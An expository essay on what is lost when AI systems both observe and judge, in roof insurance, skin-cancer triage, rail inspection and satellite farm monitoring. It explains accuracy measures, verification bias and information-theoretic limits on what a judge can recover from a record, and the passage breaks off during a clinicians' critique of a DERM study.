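# Independent Ground Truth When AI Systems Both Observe and Judge

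## What is lost when one system observes and judges

Automated remote inspection uses sensors and software to answer questions that once required a person to go and look, such as whether a roof needs replacing, a mole is cancerous, a railroad track has moved out of line, or a farmer has mowed a meadow. A camera, satellite or measuring car collects the data, software analyzes it, and an insurer, hospital, railroad or government agency acts on the result.

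*Ground truth* is the actual state of the thing being judged, as far as the best available observation can establish it. A roof inspector on a ladder gathered ground truth and made a judgment in the same visit. Once a camera and a model do both jobs, every observation may come from the camera. The system can then be wrong about a roof without anyone having evidence that contradicts its answer.

### From the world to feedback

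When an insurer assesses a roof from aerial photographs, the roof in its actual condition is the *world*. The camera on the aircraft is the *sensor*, and the photograph it saves is the *record*. A model turns the record into a *verdict*, such as a condition score. The insurer then takes an *action*: it renews the policy, raises the premium or drops the customer. *Feedback* is any evidence that later reaches the insurer about whether the verdict was right, such as a storm claim or a contractor's report submitted by an owner who objects.

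Errors can enter at every link, and where they enter determines who can find them. The insurance trade journal Carrier Management lists state regulators' concerns about the early links: trees or shadows hide the structure, the image shows the wrong building, or the image is too old to show the roof's present condition. In the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery*, the state's insurance commissioner complained that some images used in decisions against policyholders "barely identify the structure of the home". A more accurate model can't correct these errors, because it has only the image to work with. But if the model mistakes a shadow for damage, anyone who looks at the image may catch the error.

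Feedback tends to be lopsided because an owner who loses coverage has reason to complain, while an owner whose failing roof got a good score does not. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes skin-cancer triage in which a patient whose lesion the software labels benign receives the result with advice to keep watching it and to seek help if it changes. After that, discovering a mistake depends largely on the patient.

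### Who looks and who judges

In the oldest arrangement, a person visits and judges. Kiplinger's *How Drones Can Affect Your Insurance Coverage* describes how homeowners used to get a visit from an adjuster, a phone call, and a chance to explain.

In a second arrangement, a person judges a remote record. A dermatologist practicing teledermatology reads photographs from a clinic elsewhere, and a claims adjuster may work from drone pictures. Henry Maley of the claims firm Mid-America Catastrophe Services says in Insurance Business' *Drones are winning over regulators as claims chases 'fewer touches'* (2026) that drone inspection has gone from novelty to standard practice. Regulators can treat the first two arrangements as nearly equivalent. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurance Companies Evaluate Roof Risk* (2026), for example, lists in-person visits and aerial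 imagery side by side as forms of inspection.

In the third arrangement software judges the remote record, and people see only some of the cases, or none.

Only part of the loss comes from the software. Replacing visits with photographs already removes direct sight of the thing, whether a person or software reads them. The third arrangement, in which software reads the photographs, also removes the human reader who can recognize a useless picture and ask for a visit, though designers can build some of that ability into software.

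Four fields now use the third arrangement to different degrees.

In home insurance, computer-vision models score roof condition from aerial photographs, and the scores can influence eligibility, pricing and claims handling. According to United Policyholders' *insurance companies rely on aerial images to ditch risky properties*, insurers can review the images a model flags before deciding not to renew. Regulators increasingly expect a physical inspection when the image is unclear or the owner disputes it, but only for decisions against the customer, not for roofs that scored well.

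Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM, a diagnostic system from Skin Analytics, was going live across all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from autumn 2026. A dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM labels pre-cancerous or cancerous, but a patient whose lesion it labels benign can go home without a dermatologist having looked at it. NHS England recommends a second reading by a human for patients with black or brown skin, and suggests that new sites consider one for all patients at first.

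Railroads keep far more human review. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the US safety regulator, lets railroads cut visual track inspections from two a week to one if they also run an automated track-geometry measuring system at least monthly. A qualified employee must validate the data, and staff must verify every reported defect on the track. As of late October 2026, Norfolk Southern had not used this permission to reduce inspections around Altoona, Pennsylvania, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026).

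The European Union pays farmers subsidies subject to conditions on how they use their land, and its area monitoring system checks many of those conditions by satellite. In Estonia, according to the remote-sensing trade association EARSC, automated mowing detection has replaced on-the-spot checks of the grassland mowing rule. People become involved again when the satellite data are inconclusive. *Crop identification using deep learning on LUCAS crop cover photos*, a 2023 paper, describes geotagged photographs from the ground as support for such cases.

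### The case for automating

Visiting inspectors check only a sample of sites, while the Estonian system covers every registered grassland. A European Commission draft on farm monitoring describes the same change in general terms, with monitoring of all subsidy claims replacing sampled field checks. Remote sensing also allows more frequent checks. An insurer that buys periodic images can notice a new pool or a growing pile of debris between one policy term and the next.

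A track-geometry system records the distance between the rails, the difference in their height and the twist in the track, which no one can measure reliably by eye over miles of line. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), the head of the railroad regulator said the technology catches "things that human eyes miss". The track workers' union opposed reducing inspectors' visits, yet it wants geometry runs more often than the rules require. According to the Altoona Mirror, the union objects that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track-related defects and that the other 74% need a person. The union is an interested party, but if its figure is even roughly right, the machine and the inspector mostly find different defects, which is a good argument for using both rather than trading one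 for the other. A letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) says the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has also voiced concern about relying too heavily on the technology.

Inspector safety is a plausible benefit, but there is less evidence for it so far. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2025) summarizes a petition in which the railroads' trade association called visual inspections "a potential source of injury". The regulator answered that it needed data to confirm this, and that fewer injuries among train crews would not count as evidence about track inspectors.

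Many patients who don't use the software would have to wait to see a dermatologist. NICE, the institute that assesses treatments and devices for the English health service, put dermatology referrals in the UK at 1.2 million a year. By its figures, about 60% of these are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. NICE also cited a 2021 count of 659 consultant dermatologists in England, with 159 full-time posts vacant.

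### What the visit supplied besides a verdict

If an adjuster climbed onto a roof and a colleague later checked an aerial photograph, the insurer had two observations of the same shingles, which could conflict. When the photograph is the only observation, the auditor and the person hearing the appeal start from the same image as the model.

Visitors also noticed things they had not been sent to look for. Clinical experts told NICE that a face-to-face appointment allows a full-body examination, which can reveal other lesions. They also acknowledged that full-body examinations were not currently practical because of limited capacity, so patients were already missing part of this benefit. The software is designed to examine less. Staff at the imaging clinic take a medical history, but DERM assesses only the close-up images of lesions, according to Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI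 skin cancer pathways*, and it can identify six types of benign lesion and two of pre-cancer. A patient with some other skin complaint may leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis. On the railroads, current inspectors stressed the value of having experienced people look at switches and special track work, and the monthly geometry runs are not required to cover crossovers or diverging routes.

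The third product of a visit was a label, a known answer attached to an example, which developers can use to train and test later software. In farm monitoring, checked labels are already scarce. *EuroCrops* (2023), a dataset that harmonizes crop records from across the EU, uses farmers' own declarations, and official field controls check only a sparse sample of these. The European Commission has nonetheless narrowed its quality assessment of the area monitoring system with the stated aim of reducing farm visits, which would leave even fewer checked labels. Researchers are looking for substitutes. *Space2Ground 2.0* (2026) pairs satellite data with crowdsourced street-level photographs, partly to help settle disputes. The photographs at least come from a different sensor, but they cover only fields that someone drove past.

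### Measuring how often the system is right

We need a few measures to judge whether the exchange is a good one. In an invented example, a model scores 10,000 roofs, 500 of which really are damaged.

| Verdict | Really damaged | Really sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as damaged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Cleared as sound | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 100 damaged roofs that the model cleared are *misses*, and the 950 sound roofs that it flagged are *false alarms*. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that it clears, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%.

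*Predictive value* measures how often a given verdict is correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged roofs that are damaged, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared roofs that are sound, here 8,550 of 8,650, or 98.8%.

That last figure is high mainly because damage is rare. The model misses one damaged roof in five, and clearing every roof without looking would still be right 95% of the time. Predictive values also change with the rate of damage, even when the model stays the same. In a district where only 100 roofs in 10,000 are damaged, the same model's positive predictive value drops to about 7% and its negative predictive value rises to 99.8%.

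The same caution applies to published figures. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* gives DERM a negative predictive value of 99.8% for melanoma; Stanciuc quotes 98.9% from the same consultancy for dermatologists seeing patients in person. The analysis drew on 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas, so clearing every lesion without examining it would have been right 97.5% of the time. DERM's result is better than that, but the most it could have improved on that baseline was 2.5 percentage points.

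Sensitivity and specificity allow a fairer comparison of the three arrangements, and NICE reviewed two studies that reported them. In one, DERM had a sensitivity for cancer of 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. Its specificity was only 45.0%, compared with their 77.4%, so it sent many more harmless lesions onward. In the other, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 73.3%, compared with 97.0% and 71.9% for teledermatology. The uncertainty ranges for sensitivity overlapped in both studies. Neither study formally tested whether the methods were equivalent, and NICE's committee found only that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive.

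On these numbers, removing the person does not obviously make the average verdict on a lesion worse, but it is hard to confirm that this remains true. To calculate sensitivity, the insurer in the table has to find the 100 misses among 8,650 roofs that it has no particular reason to visit.

### When the reference is wrong too

Nobody has direct access to what the table's columns headed "really" record. An assessor relies on a *reference standard*, the procedure that everyone accepts as settling a case, such as a biopsy, a measurement on the track, or a roofer's inspection. These standards are sometimes wrong. In the face-to-face study, a single dermatologist's opinion served as the ground truth for lesions that nobody had biopsied, and NICE's committee was concerned that this could bias the results.

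Small errors in the reference can greatly distort the measurement. Suppose an inspector visits all 10,000 roofs and finds every damaged one, but also wrongly reports damage on 190 (2%) of the sound ones. If those mistakes are spread evenly across the sound roofs, 19 are on roofs the model flagged and 171 are on roofs it cleared. The inspector's list now has 690 damaged roofs, of which the model flagged 419. The model's measured sensitivity is 61%, although the true figure is 80%, and 171 of its 271 apparent misses are the inspector's mistakes.

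If a reviewer uses the same aerial photographs instead of visiting, misses the same 100 damaged roofs because trees hide them, and gets everything else right, measured sensitivity becomes 100%.

The visiting inspector's result looks less accurate but is far more useful, because someone can return to the 271 cleared roofs where the inspector and the model disagree and find out which was wrong. The reviewer disputes the model's 950 false alarms but agrees with it on all 8,650 cleared roofs, so nobody has a reason to go back to the 100 that are damaged. Removing the visit therefore removes a source of disagreement. Independent observers never provided certainty, since inspectors miss things and doctors differ.

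A person who reads the same record as the system can still disagree with it, provided they read it differently. NICE noted that second readers at two NHS trusts reversed between 40% and 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. Most of those reversals were probably due to caution, since DERM's measured sensitivity at the two trusts was between 96% and 100%. But the second reading was a chance to catch any cancer among the proposed discharges before the patient went home. Sites that have moved to autonomous discharge don't have this second reading.

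## Finding what could still contradict the system

A hospital trust that drops the second reading of benign verdicts still has some checks left. The patient may come back with a changed mole, or a family doctor may notice it at an appointment about something else. Before anyone can measure how often such a system is wrong, someone has to find out which of these checks exist and whether anyone receives their results.

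### Tracing the links

Start by drawing the chain from the world to feedback, with a separate link wherever information changes form or passes from one organization to another. Beside each link, write the claim that has to be true for the verdict to be right, such as "this photograph shows the insured house as it is now". Then ask three questions about each claim:

1. What observation would show that the claim is false?
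2. Who would make that observation?
3. Would it reach someone who can change the verdict or repair the system?

The answers have to describe what actually happens. A roofer could inspect any house in the country, but that doesn't answer the second question unless somebody sends one there. The chain is worth going through twice, once for a case the system flagged and once for a case it cleared, because different people have a reason to check each.

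Safety engineers already work in a similar way. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines, analysts draw a system as a set of feedback loops and work out how each control action, or its absence, could lead to a hazard. Other techniques come from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Teams that write them also list *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they target. For a roof that scored well, the doubts could be that the shingles are loose (the claim is false), that the photograph shows the neighbor's house (the evidence is bad), or that a smooth surface doesn't prove the shingles are secure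 (the inference fails).

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a strict rule for such doubts, under which a claim counts as unsupported until someone has either refuted the defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. Applied to a trace, the rule means that if nobody can say who would notice a wrong photograph, the claim that the photographs are right is unsupported, however few complaints the insurer has had.

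### What a check may share with the system

Some of the checks found in a trace will depend on the same things as the system, which makes correlated errors more likely. Nuclear engineers have the same concern about backup equipment. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, backup components of different designs may avoid a shared design fault but probably still share an environment and maintenance practices.

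A person who rereads the photograph the system used is relying on the same record, including any fault in it. Giving checkers the system's record can even make them worse at catching errors. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four language models to check whether the technical standards cited in an answer were still in force. The models read the documents themselves, and in some runs also received a record of which standards had been replaced, with half the entries deleted. Of the 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone but only one when it also had the record. The other three models got worse too. Warning the models that the record was incomplete helped three of the four catch most of the citations they had missed because of it, but also brought back false alarms. Human reviewers may behave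 differently, but it seems prudent to have them form a view before they see the system's record.

Cameras from two manufacturers still use the same type of sensor. Neither can see through a tree or under a shingle, and low sun casts the same shadows in both cameras' images.

Two models from different companies can share training labels, for instance by learning from the same inspectors' reports. If those inspectors habitually overlooked one kind of damage, both models will tend to overlook it. A test can also fail to be independent of the training data. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training and test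 questions shared patterns that let the model guess the answers, so a high score did not prove that a model had read the image.

Checks that look separate can share a *supplier*. An insurer might buy a second roof score from a rival vendor and later learn that both vendors license photographs from the same flights. A vendor that measures its own product's accuracy also chooses the test cases.

Finally, a checker may share nothing technical with the system and still have an interest in the result. A roofer who hopes to sell a new roof has a reason to find damage, and an insurer's own reviewer may know that management wants to insure fewer old roofs. The *FORTIFIED Roof Contractor Handbook*, from the insurance industry's building-safety institute, IBHS, describes one way to handle this. An independent evaluator documents the contractor's work, and IBHS reviews the photographs and paperwork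 before certifying the roof. The contractor doesn't decide whether the roof passes, but IBHS's reviewers still depend on the evaluator's record.

### One roof, link by link

Suppose an insurer buys aerial photographs once a year from one company and roof scores from another, whose model generates them from those photographs. Software renews the policy if the roof scores at least 3 out of 5, and otherwise sends the owner a notice of non-renewal. The table traces a 16-year-old shingle roof through this system.

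| What has to be true | What would show it is false | Who would see that if the roof is flagged | Who would see that if it is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage that matters is visible from above | Loose shingles or a damp attic | A roofer the owner hires to contest the notice | The owner, after a leak |
| The photograph shows this house as it is now | A wrong address, an old date, a tree in the way | The owner, if the insurer sends the photograph | Nobody |
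| The model read the photograph correctly | A careful reader's different opinion | Staff who review flagged photographs | Nobody |
| The software applied the score to the right policy | A mismatch between the files | The owner or an auditor | An auditor |
| The score predicts how the roof will fare | What happens in the next storm | Nobody at this insurer, which no longer covers the house | A claims adjuster |

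The table answers the first two questions. The third depends on procedures, which regulators have created mostly for owners of flagged roofs. According to NerdWallet, Georgia bars insurers from dropping a customer based on photographs more than a year old. Insurers must also let owners see the images and give them at least 60 days to fix any problem. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurers Evaluate Roof Risk* tells owners that insurers may reconsider if they receive corrected inspection information.

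Software can check a photograph's date and address for cleared roofs too, but a model may not report that a photograph is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. The researchers warn that a failed upload can have the same effect, so the pipeline needs a separate test that the image arrived.

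That leaves the owner and the claims adjuster to catch a bad roof that scored well. LexisNexis, which sells property data to insurers, points out in a brochure that owners are unlikely to notice a roof problem unless there is a leak or an animal gets in. Claims are better evidence. Giammanco, Weston and Pogorzelski (2023), in *Cedar Rapids, Iowa and the 2020 Midwest Derecho*, had people examine aerial images of 680 homes after a violent windstorm and compared the results with claims data from two insurers. Every home with visible shingle damage had a claim, but damage was visible in the images for only 73% of the homes with claims. The rest had damage to siding, garage doors and other parts that are hard to assess from above.

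In the invented company, though, the claims department pays a claim and closes the file. Nobody looks up the roof's score at renewal or tells the model's developer about the claim. For a cleared roof, then, the best remaining observation comes after the loss and never reaches anyone who could correct the system.

### Why a better judge is not enough

The insurer might hope to fill these gaps by buying a more capable model, but any model is limited by what the photograph holds.

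The *data-processing inequality* makes this precise. Let W be the true condition of the roof, R the record and V the verdict. If the software has only the photograph to go on, the verdict depends on the roof only through the record, an arrangement that mathematicians call a Markov chain and write W – R – V. *Mutual information*, written I(W; R), measures how much uncertainty about W is gone, on average, once someone knows R. The inequality is

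I(W; V) ≤ I(W; R).

In words, the verdict cannot contain more information about the roof than the photograph does, whatever the software does in between. *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) also gives the exact size of the gap:

I(W; R) − I(W; V) = I(W; R | V).

The right-hand side measures how much someone who already knows the verdict could still learn about the roof from the photograph. A better model or a second reader can recover at most that much. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives the equivalent result for decisions, which is that adding noise to an observation cannot reduce the lowest average loss a decision maker can achieve with it.

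On an asphalt shingle roof, for example, a strip of adhesive holds each shingle to the row below and is the shingle's main defense against wind. In *The Unsealing of Naturally Aged Asphalt Shingles*, Dixon, Prevatt and colleagues (2013) tested these strips on 27 Florida roofs by gently lifting the edge of every shingle with their fingertips. Nearly every strip held on some roofs, but on one 20-year-old roof more than 79% had come at least partly unstuck.

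Suppose two houses have shingles with the same color and wear, but one roof has firm adhesive and the other has loose shingles that still lie flat. Both roofs produce the same image from an aircraft, so no model can tell them apart from the image and, barring luck, it will be wrong about one of them. If 30% of the roofs that look like this are dangerously loose, the lowest possible error rate from the image alone is 30%, which the insurer gets by clearing them all.

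### What can be recovered

The inequality limits what the photograph contains, but it may contain more than people usually see. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that classical information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, whereas real observers can gain from further processing. For example, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that EchoNext, a model that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), outperformed cardiologists at finding structural heart disease. The recordings contained evidence that the specialists were missing. But EchoNext's developers needed more than a million electrocardiograms paired with echocardiograms (ultrasound images of the heart), according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Without the echocardiograms, they could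 not have trained the model this way or known that it was right.

Background knowledge can raise the limit itself, because the inequality applies to everything the software receives, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains. Suppose the insurer also knows the age of each look-alike roof. Half are newer, and 5% of these are loose; half are older, and 55% of these are loose. If the insurer clears the newer roofs and flags the older ones, it is wrong 25% of the time instead of 30%. In the units of the inequality, knowing the age reduces the insurer's average uncertainty per roof from 0.88 bits to 0.64.

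Real roofs show a similar pattern. Dixon and colleagues found that an average of 0.7% of shingle strips had come unsealed on roofs up to six years old, 11.8% on roofs of seven to 13 years, and 29.6% on roofs of 14 to 20 years. In the two older groups the standard deviation was about as large as the average (14 and 28 percentage points), so age is a weak predictor of unsealing on any particular old roof. Insurers may also not know a roof's age. Verisk, which sells roof assessments, describes combining aerial images with building permits and weather history. Giammanco and colleagues used permits, real-estate databases and old satellite images, and found that data became sparse for roofs older than 16 years, many of which are among those insurers most need to know about.

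A richer sensor can distinguish cases that a simpler one can't. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) reproduces brain scans from an earlier study in which software sharpened fast MRI images and introduced marks resembling disease. Other scans of the same patients, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions. Better reconstruction software can't remove this problem entirely. If two different scenes fit the same measurement, a reconstruction close to one is far from the other, so its worst-case error is at least half the difference between them.

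Iagaru and colleagues also propose a test that could help with the first row of a trace. An analyst takes a detail from another image, such as a farm building, removes any part of it that the sensor would register, and adds the rest to the reconstructed scene. If the scene still looks realistic and now contains a building, the analyst cannot tell from the sensor's data whether the building is there. The method requires a known, linear model of how the sensor turns a scene into data, so it cannot be used with many everyday systems.

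### Judges with and without the source

Withholding evidence from a judge and measuring how much worse its judgments become is difficult with roofs but easy with text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports such a test on language models that check other models' writing. Text judging is only an analogy for physical sensing. The researchers could supply the missing evidence by pasting a document into the prompt, while getting the missing evidence about a roof requires a visit or another sensor. A roof model also gets part of the evidence from a photograph, whereas the judges that weren't given the document saw none of the source.

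In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the researchers also showed it the passages, the judge flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

The main comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) assessed each claim with and without the source. They were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge with the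 source beat every judge without it. The source helped less on a separate set of long-document summaries, where it raised the score from 0.689 to 0.700.

Kumar and colleagues then had two language models revise their responses after reading a judge's comments. The models had written 1,080 responses to instructions containing requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. By the program's count, the original responses met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from an uninformed judge, the revised responses met 70%. They met 88% after feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions, and 87% when the models were simply told to revise, without feedback. The uninformed judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements they had already met.

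That judge received only the response, without the user's request, which is a harsher condition than in most real deployments. In a follow-up on 300 responses, the judge also received the request but not the specific requirements, and the share still fell by eight percentage points. On arithmetic problems, however, the loss from uninformed feedback was within the margin of error, and telling the model to revise with no feedback caused a much larger loss.

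These measurements are stronger than the theory behind them. The researchers, all from the company Hosho, wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance. They tested 81, and 32 met the thresholds they had set. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed, including every attempt to use an information measure to predict results for individual items. The researchers also caution that the three uninformed judges' similar scores show a plateau among those models but don't establish a ceiling for all judges.

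## Counting misses when only flagged cases are checked

Doctors confirm skin cancer with a *biopsy*, in which they cut out all or part of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. They rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, because the procedure leaves a scar and takes up clinic time. When software sorts the lesions, the pathologist therefore sees only tissue from the ones it flags. The biopsies reveal the software's false alarms but not the cancers it cleared, because those lesions are never tested.

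Checking only flagged cases distorts measured accuracy, an effect called *verification bias*. Suppose software examines photographs of 10,000 lesions, 200 of which are cancers. It flags 180 of the cancers and 2,000 benign lesions.

| Verdict | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 2,000 | 2,180 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,800 | 7,820 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The true sensitivity is 180 of 200, or 90%, and the true specificity is 7,800 of 9,800, or about 80%. A hospital that biopsies only the flagged lesions sees only the top row of the table. Sensitivity looks like 100% because the software flagged all 180 cancers the hospital knows about, and specificity looks like 0% because the software also flagged every lesion that the pathologist found to be benign. The hospital can still calculate the positive predictive value correctly (180 of 2,180, or about 8%), since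 that requires only flagged cases.

In practice, doctors usually test a few cleared cases too, which makes the distortion harder to spot. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them had angiography, an invasive artery examination used as the reference standard, and 427 of those had a positive scan. Among these 471 patients, the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. A specificity this low suggests that the sensitivity is inflated.

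### Estimating misses from a sample

If the hospital in the example also tested a random 10% of the cleared lesions, it would expect to find about two cancers among the 782. Each tested lesion represents ten cleared lesions, so the hospital would estimate 20 misses in all and correct its sensitivity from 100% to 90%.

This is a simple case of a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the method takes the proportion of cancers among tested cases and uses it to calculate how many to expect among the untested ones. The analyst does this separately for flagged and cleared cases. Write T+ for a flagged lesion, T− for a cleared one, D for cancer, and V for a lesion that someone has tested against the reference standard. The formula, which appears in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap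 Sampling*, is then

Sensitivity = P(T+) P(D | T+, V) / [P(T+) P(D | T+, V) + P(T−) P(D | T−, V)].

In the example, the flagged lesions contribute 0.218 × 180/2,180 = 0.018 and the cleared ones contribute 0.782 × 2/782 = 0.002. Sensitivity is 0.018/0.020, or 90%. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which used real data on a needle test for breast cancer, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed specificity.

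Two cancers are too few for a precise estimate, though. Finding two in a random 782 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 2 to 72 misses among all the cleared lesions, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. There is also a 12% chance that a sample of this size would contain no cancers. The estimate would then return to 100%, although the true figure could still be as low as about 83%. The 2,180 biopsies of flagged lesions do very little to narrow these ranges. Nearly all the uncertainty concerns the cleared lesions, so only a larger sample of those would help much.

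The correction also assumes that, among lesions with the same verdict, the chance of getting the test does not depend on whether the lesion is cancer. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. Recorded characteristics such as age may influence who gets tested, provided the analyst adjusts for them. A random draw satisfies the assumption as long as the chosen patients turn up, but a doctor's choice probably doesn't. If doctors test the most worrying of the cleared lesions, they will find a higher share of cancers than a random draw would, and the correction will overestimate the number of misses.

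Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Zhou for such cases, in which the analyst tries a range of values for how much cancer affected the chance of a test. If doctors were twice as likely to test a cleared cancer as a cleared benign lesion, the two cancers would represent only about 10 misses, and sensitivity would be 95%. If doctors were half as likely, the two would represent about 40 misses, and sensitivity would be 82%.

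If nobody tests any cleared lesion, the formula can't be used, and the analyst needs an outside estimate of how common cancer is. With the same 180 detected cancers, assuming that 2% of the lesions are cancers gives the correct sensitivity of 90%, while assuming 2.5% gives 72%.

### A weaker test for the cleared cases

A hospital can't biopsy 782 people's harmless-looking moles just to count missed cancers, so it will usually biopsy only the suspicious lesions and ask a dermatologist to assess the cleared ones. Using different reference standards for different cases is called *differential verification*.

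Suppose the dermatologist looks at all 7,820 cleared lesions but recognizes only 5 of the 20 cancers. The hospital counts 5 misses, and sensitivity appears to be 180 of 185, or 97%. Every lesion now has a recorded outcome, so there are no gaps in the data that might alert an analyst to the other 15 misses.

Medicine has long had this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up. According to the same article, checking positive results with a better test than negative results will inflate both sensitivity and specificity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* holds that the bias can go either way, which seems right, since a dermatologist who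 mistakes harmless lesions for cancer would make the software look worse than it is.

*Incorporation bias* arises when the verdict being tested influences the diagnosis it is tested against. A dermatologist who sees the software's "benign" label on a doubtful lesion may give that label some weight in the diagnosis. The software is then scored as correct for agreeing with an opinion it influenced.

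### What the DERM figures measure

DERM, the skin-cancer software that some NHS hospitals use to discharge patients, has many published results. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports on its use at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, funded the study and took part in the design, data collection and analysis. All six authors worked for or advised the company. Both hospitals switched from version A of the software to version B in April 2022.

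| Version and hospital | Sensitivity for skin cancer | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, Birmingham | 96.0% (722 of 752) | 25.3% | 98.3% |
| A, West Suffolk | 99.3% (149 of 150) | 28.5% | 99.5% |
| B, Birmingham | 98.9% (178 of 180) | 17.4% | 99.9% |
| B, West Suffolk | 100% (68 of 68) | 23.1% | 100% |

A cancer counts as detected here if DERM labeled it as one of the three main skin cancers. The two cancers that version B mislabeled in Birmingham still went to a dermatologist, because DERM had labeled them pre-cancerous. Version B labeled 1,732 lesions benign, and none had a final diagnosis of cancer. But 123 of them turned out to be pre-cancers, unusual moles or other conditions that the study defined as needing referral.

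People chose which lesions DERM assessed. A family doctor referred the patient, and a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant at an imaging center photographed up to three suspicious lesions using an iPhone with a magnifying lens. The same staff had to exclude unsuitable lesions, such as those that were too large for the lens, under a nail, on the palms or soles, or hidden by hair or a tattoo. Excluded lesions went to a hospital dermatologist. A melanoma that nobody noticed or photographed doesn't appear in the table, although the patient would reasonably consider it a miss.

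A lesion needed a biopsy result to count as cancer, but only a dermatologist's opinion to count as benign. When DERM cleared a lesion, the first opinion came from a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics, who read the patient's history and looked at the smartphone images but didn't see the patient. If the dermatologist agreed with DERM, the patient left the urgent pathway, which happened in 2,027 cases over the whole period. The evidence that DERM was right in those cases was largely a second reading of the same photographs.

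The second readers found misses. With version A, they overturned 583 of 1,561 proposed discharges, and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. With version B, they overturned 734 of 1,783, and the study recorded no cancers among them. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that the dermatologists making the final diagnosis could see DERM's output. They argued that this was unlikely to bias the results, because doctors are generally skeptical of AI and the second readers were looking for its mistakes. The number of discharges the second readers overturned supports that argument, at least for them.

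After discharge, the study could detect a missed cancer only if the patient came back. It counted a cancer as missed by the service if the patient returned with the same lesion within six months of discharge. No such case had turned up for either version, and Thomas and colleagues reported the whole service's sensitivity as "100% to date".

Six months is a short time for this purpose. In the Birmingham service, four earlier lesions turned out to be cancer when the patient came back, and only one of the four returned within six months. None of the four was simply a cancer that DERM wrongly discharged, but they show how long patients can take to return. Patients may also return outside the urgent pathway, since Thomas and colleagues note that about a quarter of melanomas are found in routine referrals or follow-up appointments. They recommend checking whether a hospital has better data for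 finding patients who return elsewhere.

### The clinicians' objections

In a *Commentary* in the same journal, three clinicians, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), disputed the study's conclusion that there was enough evidence to drop the second reading. They first pointed out that DERM had assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 cases. The study attributed the missing cases to exclusion criteria and technical problems but gave no breakdown, so readers could not tell whether difficult cases had dropped out.

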